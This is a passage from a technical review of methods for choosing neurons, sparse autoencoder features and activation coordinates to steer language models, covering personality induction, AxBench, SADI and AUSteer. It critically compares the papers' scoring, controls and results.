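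The statements also describe traits without displaying them. "Is original, comes up with new ideas" describes open-mindedness, but its wording is not especially open-minded. Half the statements for each trait describe its opposite. For example, "Prefers to have others take charge" is an Extraversion item because people who agree with it score lower on Extraversion. A unit with a high AP for Extraversion must therefore respond to the topic of sociability and assertiveness, at either end of the scale. Clamping that unit might lead a model to label a sentence "Extraversion", but there is no reason to expect it to make the model more outgoing. Harada and Hamada say they are studying how models recognize these concepts, not how models behave. The experiment fits that purpose, but it can't settle whether neurons can give a model a personality.

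### Selecting neurons while the model plays a part

Deng, Tang and colleagues (2024) addressed that question in *Neuron-based Personality Trait Induction in Large Language Models*. They wrote 180,000 questions about everyday situations, such as whether to approach an influential stranger at a party. Llama 3 8B Instruct answered them after a prompt that described one pole of a trait, for example an extraverted or an introverted person. For each neuron, they computed the share of generated tokens on which it was active under each pole, then subtracted one share from the other. They kept every neuron with a difference of more than 10 percentage points, around 20,000 per trait.

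This selector differs from AP on questionnaire items in two useful ways. Both groups of texts answer the same kinds of questions, so a neuron isn't selected just for responding to the topic of parties. The model also writes the texts itself, in character, so the selected neurons are at least active while it produces the trait. They may still only detect the trait, either in the prompt's description or in what the model has just written.

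To induce a pole, Deng and colleagues prevent the opposite pole's neurons from going above zero and add to each of the desired pole's neurons

1.4 · a_95 · f(δ)

Here a_95 is the 95th percentile of the neuron's activation, δ is the difference in how often it is active, and f rises smoothly from 0 to 1, reaching 0.5 when δ is 15 percentage points. If a neuron with a 95th percentile of 2 is active on 50 percent of extraverted tokens and 20 percent of introverted ones, f is 0.82 and its activation increases by about 2.3. With a difference of 10 points, it increases by about 1.1.

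Like LAPE, this method uses only one of the two factors in a gated neuron's activation. If the other factor is negative, raising a "positive" neuron makes it subtract more from the residual stream.

The intervention works anyway. The test prompt asks the model to answer as a real person and doesn't mention a trait. A GPT-4o judge rates how strongly each answer shows the trait, from 1 to 5. The final score adds the rating for the high pole to the reversed rating for the low pole, for a maximum of 10. An intervention that did nothing would score about 6, because an answer rated s counts as s for one pole and 6 − s for the other. General damage to the model would also score about 6 if it affected both runs in the same way. Only an intervention that pushes the two poles apart can score higher, so this scoring provides much of what a random control would have provided.

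The neurons scored 9.43 on average. *Beyond Static Personas* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) later tested the method on new questions covering 30 topics and on two newer models.

| Method | Llama 3 8B, original questions | Llama 3 8B, new questions | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One adjective in the prompt | 8.39 | 8.70 | 8.63 | 9.20 |
| Full description in the prompt | 9.43 | 9.10 | 9.35 | 9.37 |
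| Neurons | 9.43 | 9.09 | 9.83 | 9.55 |
| Fine-tuning | 9.61 | 9.27 | – | – |

So in Llama, changing thousands of neurons works about as well as describing the personality in the prompt. Human judges ranked the neuron method slightly ahead of the description in Deng and colleagues' study and slightly behind it in Wei and colleagues' study. The neuron method does better in the two newer models, but many of these scores are close to the maximum, which makes it hard to tell good methods apart.

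The method's success may not depend on the choice of neurons. *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) scored 9.60 on the same benchmark without selecting any neurons. It added the mean difference in activations between trait-expressing and trait-suppressing answers to the residual stream at one layer.

### Why open questions are easier

Deng and colleagues' results seem to contradict the weak effect on one-word answers because the two tasks differ. A question about a party can be answered in the voice of any personality, while a questionnaire item has a correct label. Deng and colleagues also intervene at every token, and an anxious first sentence makes an anxious second one more likely. Similarly, in the language experiments, clamping worked best when the prompt left the output language open.

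Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, found direct evidence that the prompt can override steering. They had Llama 3.3 70B fill in a Big Five questionnaire as 406 fictional characters, then used linear regression to find a direction in the residual stream for each trait. These directions cleanly separated adjectives for the two poles of a trait. When the model had to choose the five of ten statements that suited it best, steering along the Extraversion direction reliably shifted its choices from introverted to extraverted ones. The same steering had no visible effect at any strength when the prompt included a description of an extraverted character.

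Frising and Balcells also saw little effect on longer, open-ended answers. Their method may explain this apparent second conflict with Deng and colleagues. They added their vector only at the last token of the prompt, so it had to influence a whole answer from one position. They also judged these answers by reading them, without a score that could detect small changes.

### What the neurons cost

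Deng and colleagues report modest side effects. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell by at most 4.1 points, from 77.9 to 73.8 percent, with the neurons for low openness. In *DPN-LE*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on the same model with the same strength and found much larger losses. From a baseline of 75.4 percent, accuracy fell by an average of 16 points for the high poles and 41 for the low ones. For low openness it fell by 66 points, to about 9 percent.

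They don't explain the disagreement. The two tests may prompt the model or score its answers differently, which could matter because a model playing a closed-minded person may not cooperate. Wei and colleagues noticed that steering toward low openness sometimes makes a model refuse to engage. If that happened here, the maths score would reflect the personality as much as any damage from the steering.

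Zheng and colleagues also tried using fewer neurons. Whether a neuron's activation differed between the poles was a weak filter, because in layer 12 of Llama 3 8B, 29 percent of neurons differ between high-trait and low-trait texts by more than 0.8 standard deviations, averaged over the five traits. So they also required the raw difference in activation to be among the largest 0.5 percent, which left about 700 neurons for each pole, compared with more than 21,000 for the earlier method. Adding a multiple of the mean difference to these neurons gave a trait score of 9.11, and GSM8K scores fell by an average of 10 points for the high poles and 5 for the low ones.

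These two results probably come from different settings. In a separate test of steering strength, the strength used for GSM8K gave a trait score of only 8.02. A stronger intervention would presumably have reduced accuracy more, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from choosing better neurons and how much from steering them less strongly.

The test of how many neurons to use is easier to interpret. Keeping the top 3 percent of neurons instead of the top 0.5 percent raised the trait score only from 8.59 to 8.68 but lowered fluency from 9.33 to 7.78 out of 10. Keeping only the top 0.1 percent lowered the trait score to 7.55.

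## Sparse autoencoder features: detecting a concept and promoting it

Changing thousands of neurons affects more than the intended concept, partly because many of them are polysemantic. The units of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), called features, are meant to avoid this problem. A feature that responds only to birds would be a more precise detector than most neurons, but it wouldn't necessarily be better at making a model write about birds.

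An SAE is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model, usually the residual stream x after one layer. An encoder converts x into a much longer list of feature activations a, nearly all of them zero, and a decoder tries to rebuild x from that list:

a = σ(W_enc · x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec · a + b_dec

Training penalises both the error in x̂ and the number or size of the active features, and the function σ sets low values to zero. Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, includes one with about 16,000 features, of which about 116 are active at a time. Each feature has a decoder vector, its column of W_dec, with the same number of dimensions as the residual stream. To steer with a feature, a researcher adds a multiple of this vector to the stream or clamps the feature's activation from a_f to a chosen value g. If the researcher also adds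 back the part of x missing from x̂, clamping changes the stream by (g − a_f) · w_dec, which has the same form as the change from clamping a neuron.

Training links a feature's input and output more closely than a neuron's. It fits the feature's decoder vector to what the residual stream contains when the feature is active, so a bird feature's vector should be part of how the model represents birds at that layer. Later layers may still use this representation for something other than writing about birds.

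### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve ways of steering, two of them based on SAEs, on two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts come from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes short descriptions of SAE features. A language model writes each description after looking at texts that activate the feature.

The steered model receives an ordinary instruction and should answer it while working in the concept. A judge model rates the response 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept (C), how well it relates to the instruction (I) and how fluent it is (F). The response's score is the harmonic mean

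3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

or 0 if any rating is 0. A fluent, relevant response that mentions the concept awkwardly gets 3 / (1 + 1/2 + 1/2) = 1.5. One that is full of the concept but ignores the instruction gets 0. For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths, picked the best on five instructions and reported the score on five others.

They also tested how well each method detects the concept in labelled texts. These are some of their results for layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B.

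| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.940 | 1.075 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.966 | 0.630 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | – | 0.602 |
| Mean difference in the residual stream | 0.955 | 0.322 |
| SAE feature behind the description | 0.631 | 0.191 |
| SAE-A | 0.924 | 0.186 |
| Linear probe | 0.933 | 0.108 |

ReFT-r1, the paper's own method, learns one direction per concept for both detection and steering. LoRA trains a small set of added weights. Both do far better than the SAE features, and a written prompt does better than all the other methods. The lowest possible score above zero is 1, so an average of 0.191 means that at least about 81 percent of the responses scored zero on at least one of the three ratings.

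SAE-A applies the recipe from the earlier sections to SAE features. For each concept, Wu and colleagues had 72 positive and 72 negative training texts. They computed each feature's AUROC from its maximum activation on each text and steered with the highest-scoring feature. Compared with the default features, this raised the detection AUROC on new texts from 0.631 to 0.924, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.191 to 0.186. Across both models and all four layers, the average steering score was 0.165 for the default features and 0.157 for SAE-A.

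This comparison shows that a much better detector can be no better for steering. The probe is a more extreme case, with excellent detection and the worst steering in the table. The comparison doesn't test whether it is better to choose features by detection or by promotion, because Neuronpedia also bases its descriptions on what activates a feature.

The detection task may also be too easy. A classifier that only counts words reached an AUROC of 0.904 on it, so SAE-A could do well by finding features for typical words. GPT-4o mini wrote the positive training texts and Gemma wrote the negative ones, so some features may have scored well by responding to a difference in style. The test set partly controls for both problems because it includes texts by GPT-4o mini that use a related word in another sense.

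Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor descriptions explain some of the SAEs' failure. If the description doesn't fit the feature, even a feature that steers perfectly towards its real concept gets a low score.

### Reading a vector as words

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, blame the choice of features instead. To see what a feature promotes, they use the logit lens, which treats a vector inside the model as if it were the final residual stream. It applies the model's last normalisation to the vector, then takes the dot product with every token's output vector. The tokens with the highest dot products are those the vector would promote if no other layers followed.

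The lens works equally well on a feature's decoder vector, a neuron's output weights or the steering vector Δ of a set of neurons. For a set, reading Δ is better than reading each neuron separately, because the neurons' effects can cancel. Suppose one neuron's output weights have dot products of 2 with "sparrow" and 3 with "court", and another's have 2 and −3. The first neuron seems to be about courts when read separately, but raising both neurons' activations by 1 adds 4 to the logit of "sparrow" and nothing to that of "court", ignoring normalisation.

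The lens always returns a list of top tokens, even for a random vector, so the list is informative only if the tokens have something in common. The lens also doesn't measure strength, because normalisation makes the output the same for a vector and for twice that vector. A concept such as politeness may also have no typical tokens.

The larger problem is that the lens skips all the layers between the intervention and the output. In early layers, it may show the current word instead of the next one. Gemma 2 uses the same vectors to represent tokens at the input and to score them at the output, and early in the network the stream probably still resembles the current token's vector. A direction that the lens decodes as "primary" may therefore only indicate that the current word is "primary", and steering with it could promote whatever usually follows that word.

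### Input and output features

Arad and colleagues use the lens to give each feature two scores. For the input score, they collect between 20 and 100 sentences that strongly activate the feature and find the token in each sentence where the activation is highest. The score is the share of these tokens that are among the feature's top 20 lens tokens. It is high if the feature responds to the words that its decoder vector appears to promote.

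For the output score, they give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raise the feature by ten times the largest feature activation on the prompt. Of the feature's 20 lens tokens, they take the one that the model now ranks highest as its next token. If this token has rank r and probability p, and the vocabulary contains |V| tokens, they compute

P = (1 − r/|V|) · p

S_out = P(with steering) − P(without steering)

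Weighting by rank makes almost no difference. A token at rank r has a probability of at most 1/r, so the weighting changes P by at most 1/|V|, or about 0.000004 for Gemma 2. On a neutral prompt, where the unsteered probability is close to zero, the output score is nearly equal to the steered probability of one token. The score tests whether the lens's prediction still holds after the remaining layers have processed the altered stream.

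One feature in layer 8 has the lens tokens "primary", "Primary" and other spellings of the word, an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. When Arad and colleagues used it to steer the model strongly after "She saw a", the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 has the lens tokens "hair" and "hairs", an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. At a suitable strength, the model continued the same prompt by describing a girl in the crowd, "her hair a mess, but her hair was hers". At a higher strength, it repeated "hair".

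The two examples separate detection from promotion less cleanly than the scores suggest. At medium strength, steering with the "primary" feature produced a sentence about a teacher responsible for teaching the woman's son. Arad and colleagues list this as no effect, but someone trying to steer towards education might be satisfied with it. The "hair" feature may also detect hair despite its input score of 0. It may be most active just before the word, on "her long brown", in which case its maximum over a text would still separate texts about hair from others. AP and AUROC would then rank it highly, because they don't depend on which token activates the feature.

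Arad and colleagues computed both scores for 100 random features in every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of the layers, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero. This pattern reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in the layers between. The results resemble what Geva and colleagues found for neurons in 2020, where input and output matched only in the later layers. Low output scores don't necessarily mean that early features can't steer. A feature with a low score may have little effect, or it may promote words the lens didn't predict, as with "school".

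Features in late layers aren't necessarily easy to steer with either. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) first selected SAE features by how much more often they were active on task prompts than on neutral ones, then dropped those that barely changed the output probabilities. In a 9-billion-parameter model, 2.7 percent of the remaining features in layer 20 needed more strength than the largest tested, compared with 46 percent in layer 36.

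Few features have both a high input score and a high output score, and steering with those that do can produce a token other than their top lens token. One such feature, in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B, has an input score of 0.87, an output score of 0.22 and "contact" as its top lens token, but steering with it produces "lenses", which is further down its list of 20. Another has "missions" as its top token but produces "statement". To check whether this is typical, Arad and colleagues measured how often the produced token and the top lens token occur together in web text. For features with a high input score, the two tended to occur together often, whatever the output score. A feature that detects a word therefore often promotes words that appear near it in text.

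### How much the filter gains

Arad and colleagues first tested the output score by counting how many of a feature's 20 lens tokens appeared in steered text. The average was about 0.5 to 0.6 per text for all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with an output score of at least 0.9. Selecting the same number of features at random did not raise the average. But the output score already measures whether steering promotes these tokens, so the result mainly confirms that an effect on the next word extends to 20 words.

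AxBench is a better test because its judge checks for the concept rather than the lens tokens. Arad and colleagues steered with AxBench's default features for Gemma-2-9B, then averaged the results only over features above a minimum output score.

| Features or method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as AxBench reports it | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, new run without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
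| Output score of at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| Output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA, as AxBench reports it | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1, as AxBench reports it | 0.630 | 0.401 |

In their published abstract, Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement that matches existing supervised methods. This improvement is relative to AxBench's figures, with the layer 20 score rising from 0.191 to 0.546. Compared with their own unfiltered run, which used the same judge and procedure, the gain is 1.9-fold at layer 20 and only 1.2-fold at layer 31. At layer 31, three-quarters of the apparent improvement over AxBench was already present in the unfiltered run.

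Arad and colleagues suggest that their sample of instructions or an unstable judge raised the unfiltered scores. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge and took many instructions from other datasets. Their way of averaging probably matters too. AxBench computes a harmonic mean for each response and averages the results, while Arad and colleagues average each rating over five responses and then take the harmonic mean. Suppose one fluent response includes the concept but ignores the instruction, and another follows the instruction but omits the concept. Under AxBench's method, both score 0. Averaging first gives ratings of 1, 1 and 2, for a score of 1.2, although neither response accomplished the task. Averaging first never gives a lower score than AxBench's method and can give a much higher one. The scores for LoRA and ReFT-r1 would probably also have risen in the new run, so the table can't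 show that filtered SAE features match them.

The filtered averages also cover fewer concepts. AxBench assigns one feature to each concept, so removing a feature removes its concept from the average without improving steering for that concept. The paper doesn't report how many concepts remain. Among the random features in the earlier test, a minimum of 0.01 removed about 60 percent, and 0.1 must remove at least as many. If a quarter of the concepts at layer 20 passed the strictest filter with an average of 0.546, the other three-quarters would have averaged about 0.21.

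The output score thus helps predict which features will steer well, at least at layer 20. To show that it improves steering for a given concept, an experiment would have to use the score to choose among several candidate features for each concept. Comparing LoRA and the SAE features on the surviving concepts alone would also show whether those concepts are simply easier to steer, as a concrete word like "hair" might be.

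### Detectors that steer after all

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, got good steering from features that they selected mainly by detection. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each SAE feature, they calculated the share of a post's tokens on which it was active and predicted the tag if this share exceeded a threshold. They compared the predictions with the real tags using a version of the F1 score:

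2·TP / (2·TP + w·FP + FN)

TP, FP and FN are the numbers of correct detections, false alarms and misses. The weight w depends on how common the tag is. With the paper's settings, w is about 10 for a tag on 1 percent of posts, so one false alarm counts as much as about ten misses. This weighting favors strict thresholds and features that stay active through much of a post, whereas SAE-A needs only one strong activation.

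Jørgensen and Hansen removed rare tags and any features with an output score below 0.001, then kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs from each forum. In two layers of Gemma-2-9B, the features from several forums scored about as well as LoRA did in AxBench. Dropping the output score from the selection made little difference. Features that detected a topic well were therefore usually good at making the model produce it, which surprised Jørgensen and Hansen.

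Better labels are only part of the explanation. Jørgensen and Hansen's selected features still steered better than random features when both had their original Neuronpedia descriptions. But the selection also changed which concepts they tested. AxBench requires a feature for each of 500 given concepts, while they kept only the concepts with the best match. Prompting also scored higher on their tags than on AxBench's descriptions, which suggests that the tags are easier for any method. LoRA might also have scored higher on the tags, but its score comes from the original concepts. The approach also failed to steer Llama 3.1 8B well with SAEs from a different collection.

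In one of their examples of success, with an "alcohol" feature clamped, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and added a warning to drink responsibly, which scored 1.5. In another example, with an ornithology feature clamped, it described Walt Disney as a "mousey-looking bird" who grew up among finches and sparrows. The judge mistakenly gave this 0 on whether it included the concept, which makes the feature look worse than it is.

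Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three models to test whether more interpretable SAEs are generally better at steering. They measured an SAE's interpretability by how well a judge could predict, from a description of a feature, which texts would activate it. This measure had a rank correlation of 0.298 with the AxBench steering score, which means that when two of the SAEs differ on both measures, the more interpretable one steers better about 65 percent of the time. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs and absent or reversed among those with more than 500 active features.

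They then selected features by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence, measured as the average log-probability of its most likely next tokens. They report that this steered 52.52 percent better than selecting by Arad and colleagues' output score, and the correlation with interpretability fell to about zero. Their measure doesn't depend on which tokens change, so it mainly screens out features that do very little. They also tested several groups of features and kept the best group for each SAE, which may account for some of the gain.

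A single top-ranked feature may also miss part of a concept, because SAEs often split one concept over several features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found across several tasks and steering methods that the features with the highest statistical scores were not the best choice. Features whose vectors were similar in direction to a probe for the concept steered about equally well, so keeping only the top few may leave out useful parts of the concept.

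### Features and neurons compared

SAE features should at least be more selective than ordinary units. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) compared them with "neurons", by which they mean coordinates of a layer's hidden state, not feed-forward units. For each concept in a dataset, they listed the 80 units with the highest average activation. They then measured overlap by dividing the number of units on every list by the number on at least one. If two concepts shared 44 units, the overlap would be 44/116, or 38 percent.

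For four parts of speech, the overlap was about 38 percent in Gemma-2-2B itself and 18 percent in an SAE with 16,000 features. A larger SAE, with 65,000 features, had less overlap on all five datasets. Some of the difference may come from coordinates that have high values on every text. These would be on every list, but AP, AUROC and the mean difference would rank them low because they don't distinguish the concepts.

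A second measure avoids this problem by comparing the full distribution of each unit's activations across concepts. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for fully separate ones. For four kinds of news story, the average was 0.37 for the model's coordinates, 0.65 for the smaller SAE and 0.71 for the larger one.

This selectivity made it easier to damp a concept without affecting others. Fereidouni and colleagues applied AurA, the damping method for toxicity neurons, to both kinds of unit and measured how much more accuracy the model lost on the target concept than on the rest. For the news stories, the difference was 11 percentage points with the model's coordinates and 58 with the larger SAE. Perplexity rose by 2.1 with the coordinates and by 0.6 with the SAE. AurA was more precise on SAE features than on coordinates in all 40 comparisons, but zeroing the units was more precise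 on SAE features in only 19.

These tests measure whether the model still recognises a concept, not whether it writes about that concept. They support using SAE features to remove a concept selectively, but provide little evidence about which feature to raise to promote one. They also don't show how SAE features compare with feed-forward neurons.

### Neurons that are sparse by design

An SAE describes a model that wasn't built to be sparse, and two SAEs trained on the same activations can find different features. Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, built sparsity into the model itself, introducing it gradually over the first fifth of training. After each layer except the last two, their models keep the 64 largest of the 1,024 or 2,048 coordinates in the hidden state and set the others to zero. These coordinates are their "neurons". Later layers use them directly,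 so there is no decoder that could misrepresent what the model does.

The largest model performed considerably worse than an ordinary model of the same width and depth, though Takahashi and colleagues describe the drop in performance as modest. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text was 22.0, compared with 11.7 for the ordinary model. On ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, accuracy fell from 64 to 33 percent.

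They selected neurons only by the inputs that activate them, choosing those that respond to a narrow group of related tokens, and labelled them by hand. To steer, they added a constant, usually between 5 and 30, to one neuron at every token. After "Once upon a time", a "science" neuron in layer 17 led to a story about scientists, and a "history" neuron in layer 18 led to one about Greeks and Romans. A "number" neuron produced a nearly meaningless string of number words. The "work" neuron led to text about a power plant and engines "driven by" other engines, which fits the physical sense of work better than the sense of jobs.

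These are single samples without a random control, so they don't show how often a detector in such a model promotes its concept. The "work" neuron is also in layer 22 of 24, the last sparse layer. Only two layers separate it from the output, so its effect, like that of Radford and colleagues' sentiment unit, had little chance to change before reaching the output. By the end of training, the same coordinate responds selectively to "work" in nearly every layer, so raising it by the same amount in layers 5 and 22 would show how much the distance to the output matters.

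## Ranking by matched pairs of good and bad answers

If a researcher's bird texts and comparison texts come from different sources, the top-ranked neurons may detect the source instead of the birds. Matched pairs reduce this problem. The researcher writes two texts with the same question, one with a good answer and one with a bad answer, and subtracts a neuron's activation on the bad text from its activation on the good one. The question's effect on the neuron appears in both activations and cancels. In this work, the "concept" is usually a correct answer, and researchers measure success by accuracy on a benchmark.

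Suppose a neuron's activation is 10 on questions about sport and 0 on questions about cooking, plus 1 whenever the answer is good. With one pair of answers on each topic, the activations for the good and bad answers are 11 and 10 on sport, and 1 and 0 on cooking. AUROC compares every good answer with every bad one, and is 0.75 here because the good cooking answer ranks below the bad sport answer. But the good answer has the higher activation in both pairs.

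Shuffling the pairs would leave the mean difference unchanged, because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages. The mean difference benefits from matched pairs only because both groups then contain the same questions. The pairing itself adds information only to a score that evaluates each pair separately.

### SADI: scaling the units that differ most

Wang, Yang and Peng (2025), in *Semantics-Adaptive Activation Intervention for LLMs via Dynamic Steering Vectors*, built a method called SADI on such pairs. They add a correct answer and a random wrong answer to each question, read every unit's activation at the last token, and average the differences. They keep the K units with the largest average difference and leave the rest alone. When the model answers a new question, they change each selected activation from h to

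h + δ · h

With δ = 5, an activation of 2 becomes 12, and an activation of 0 stays 0. The pairs therefore determine only which units change, while the size and sign of each change depend on the current input.

On seven multiple-choice tasks, SADI raised the average accuracy of Llama 2 7B Chat from 64.9 to 70.1 percent when it selected attention heads. When it selected feed-forward neurons, accuracy reached 67.2 percent, less than the 68.4 percent from adding a fixed mean-difference vector to the residual stream without selecting any units.

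The random control also gives only limited support for SADI's way of choosing heads. Wang and colleagues report that random heads give lower accuracy than the heads SADI selects, but random heads still beat the unsteered model on all five tasks in the comparison. They produced about a fifth of SADI's gain on COPA, a test of cause and effect, and nearly half on StoryCloze, a test of story endings. On WinoGrande, which asks what a blank in a sentence refers to, they produced more than nine-tenths. Much of the benefit on some tasks therefore comes from amplifying heads in general. The method is also sensitive to its settings. On COPA, changing the number of heads by two at the same strength could cut accuracy from 77 percent to zero, which on a two-choice task means that the model stopped giving usable answers.

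The TruthfulQA results help show whether units that detect a property also produce it. When Wang and colleagues scaled coordinates of the hidden state, the model gave the true answer the highest probability among the listed options 67 percent of the time, up from 33. But when the model had to write its own answers, scaling reduced the share of truthful ones from 67 to 35 percent. The multiple-choice result is probably too high, because they chose and tested the units on the same 817 questions. The fall in written answers is more striking given that overlap, which should have favored the scaled model.

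### AUSteer: counting pairs

Feng and colleagues object to SADI's ranking because activations grow with depth, so large raw differences tend to come from late layers. This fits SADI's own results on StoryCloze, where the 100 neurons with the largest differences were concentrated in the later layers, especially the last.

The alternative, AUSteer, uses the direction of the difference in activation and ignores its size. For each unit, it computes r_pos, the share of pairs in which the unit's activation is higher on the good answer, and r_neg, the share in which it is lower. The unit's score is the larger of the two. Multiplying all of a unit's activations by 100 would not change its score, so scores can be compared across layers. Chance is a small problem, because with 1,000 pairs the highest-scoring of 131,072 unrelated units would reach only about 0.57.

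If the texts in the opening example are paired in the order listed, neuron A is higher on the positive text in all four pairs, so it scores 1. (It would score 0.75 if the positive text with an activation of 1 were paired with the negative text with an activation of 2.) Neuron B is higher on the positive text in one pair, 20 against 0.2, and lower in the other three, 0.1 against 0.2. It therefore scores 0.75, and AUSteer treats it as a unit to steer downward, although its mean difference is large and positive.

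The intervention is proportional, like SADI's, but has a direction. The activation x becomes x + γx, where

γ = α · r_pos if r_pos is larger, and γ = −α · r_neg otherwise

With α = 0.5, an activation of 4 in neuron A becomes 6. In neuron B, an activation of 20 becomes 12.5, while one of 0.1 barely changes. This proportional rule fits poorly with the count. In the count, B's one large response is only one vote out of four and is outvoted, but the rule then acts almost entirely on large responses.

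In the main experiments, the best values of α ranged from 8 to 100, which is large enough to flip the sign of every unit steered downward. With α = 8, A's activation of 4 becomes 36, and B's activation of 20 becomes −100. Feng and colleagues say that scaling preserves an activation's sign, but for units steered downward this is true only while α · r_neg is below 1.

Negative activations cause a related problem, because the direction in which the rule moves a unit depends on the unit's sign as well as on the count. AUSteer's units are coordinates of the output of an attention head or feed-forward layer, rather than hidden neurons, and they can be positive or negative. For example, a coordinate might average −3 on good answers and −5 on bad ones. If it is higher on the good answer in every pair, then with α = 8 the rule multiplies it by 9. A value of −3 becomes −27, which is far below the average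 for bad answers.

### One dimension against a whole head

To argue for steering single coordinates, Feng and colleagues tested one attention head in layer 27 of Llama 2 7B Chat on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The unsteered model answered 70.5 percent correctly, and SADI raised this to 73.7 percent. They then steered individual coordinates of the head's output, testing every fourth one of the 128. Some lowered accuracy and others raised it, with coordinate 84 alone reaching 74.5 percent. Steering four helpful coordinates together raised accuracy further, but adding two harmful ones lowered it.

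They describe no separate set of questions for finding the best coordinate, so they apparently picked it on the same questions they used to score it. If steering changes one answer in ten and each change is equally likely to help or hurt, the best of 32 useless coordinates would gain about 1.1 points by luck on BoolQ's 3,270 test questions. That is more than coordinate 84's lead over SADI, but much less than its lead over the unsteered model. So steering a single coordinate probably can help on this task, but the test doesn't establish that it beats SADI.

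It also provides no evidence about the ranking, because Feng and colleagues found coordinate 84 by trying it out, which directly measures its effect on the model's output. In their example, raising it makes "yes" more likely and "no" less likely on a question whose answer is "yes". If the model answers "no" too often, a coordinate that promotes "yes" on every question would raise accuracy without detecting correct answers.

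The test does support their explanation of why coordinates differ. They multiplied two coordinates of this head by increasingly large factors, up to 100,000. The model's next-word probabilities settled into a stable pattern for each coordinate, and the two patterns grew more different from each other. This is expected, because each coordinate of a head has its own output weights.

### Results across models and tasks

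The main comparison covers BoolQ, COPA, WinoGrande and two sets of school maths problems. AUSteer steers at most 100 coordinates, either in attention heads or in feed-forward outputs. These are the average accuracies in percent.

| Model | Unsteered | SADI | AUSteer, attention | AUSteer, feed-forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 56.01 | 59.49 | 59.64 | 61.34 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 78.21 | 82.05 | 82.83 | 83.96 |
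| Qwen3 8B | 78.64 | 80.80 | 83.21 | 81.50 |

Gains over the unsteered model were usually 1 to 3 points in Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B. AUSteer also did better than SADI at reducing toxic text and at producing answers that a judge model preferred, though the preference test used only 200 prompts.

Feng and colleagues tuned both α and the number of units for each task. In one case, the best setting was two units with α = 100. Tuning on the test questions would inflate these results, but it doesn't seem to be the main source of the gain. When they tuned on only 100 validation examples, the average for Llama 2 was 61.03 percent instead of 61.34.

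The choice of which SADI version to compare with matters more. The comparison includes two versions of AUSteer but only the attention-head version of SADI. The SADI paper also reports Llama 2 results for the versions that scale feed-forward neurons and hidden-state coordinates. On each of three tasks, the best of SADI's three versions comes very close to the best of AUSteer: 76.25 against 76.27 percent on BoolQ, 82.20 against 82.80 on COPA, and 53.04 against 53.28 on WinoGrande. AUSteer's remaining advantage is that it achieves these results with few units. Using more units makes it perform worse, and on COPA the gain disappears entirely at 1,000 units.

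### The argument about causes

In an appendix, Feng and colleagues argue that their score reflects a causal effect on the output. If m is the difference in a unit's activation between the good and the bad text, then the resulting difference in the model's logits o is approximately

Δo ≈ (∂o/∂x) · m

They conclude that a unit with a consistently positive m consistently favors the good answer. But that depends on the derivative ∂o/∂x, which the score leaves out. For example, a unit with m = 2 in every pair scores 1. If raising it by 1 adds 0.5 to the right answer's logit, its contribution is +1. If raising it by 1 subtracts 0.5, the contribution is −1, and if the derivative is zero, the contribution is 0. Gradient-based selectors estimate this derivative. Even the correct derivative would be measured at the wrong point in the text, because the texts already contain the answer and steering has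 to work before the model has given one.

Pairs don't remove every accidental difference. If the correct answer is "yes" on 60 of 100 questions, a unit that detects only the word "yes" activates more strongly on the good answer in 60 pairs and scores 0.6.

The experiment in the same appendix is better evidence than the derivation. In Gemma 2 9B, choosing units by the count gave an average accuracy of 83.96 percent, choosing by activation difference gave 83.12, and choosing at random gave 79.08, less than a point above the unsteered model. Selecting units that distinguish good answers from bad ones therefore raised accuracy by almost 5 points over random selection, though nothing indicates that the random units matched the others in layer or in the size of the change. Counting instead of averaging added only 0.84 points. The objection about depth is correct but seems to matter little in practice,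 and most of the units that AUSteer selects are in the middle and later layers.

Feng and colleagues also tried damping the lowest-scoring units in Llama 2 instead of amplifying the top ones, and the results weaken the case for amplifying the top units on some tasks. On COPA, damping hardly helped, reaching 71.6 percent against AUSteer's 82.8. On WinoGrande it reached 53.1 percent against AUSteer's 53.3, so damping alone gave almost the whole gain.

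### Neurons that change sign

The paired answers can also include long chains of reasoning. In *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons*, Dong, Yan and colleagues (2026) sampled several solutions to each maths or coding problem and paired correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem. They averaged each feed-forward neuron's activation over all the tokens of a solution and computed the mean difference between correct and incorrect solutions. They kept only neurons whose average activation was positive on correct solutions and negative on incorrect ones, or the reverse, and selected the 50 with the largest differences.

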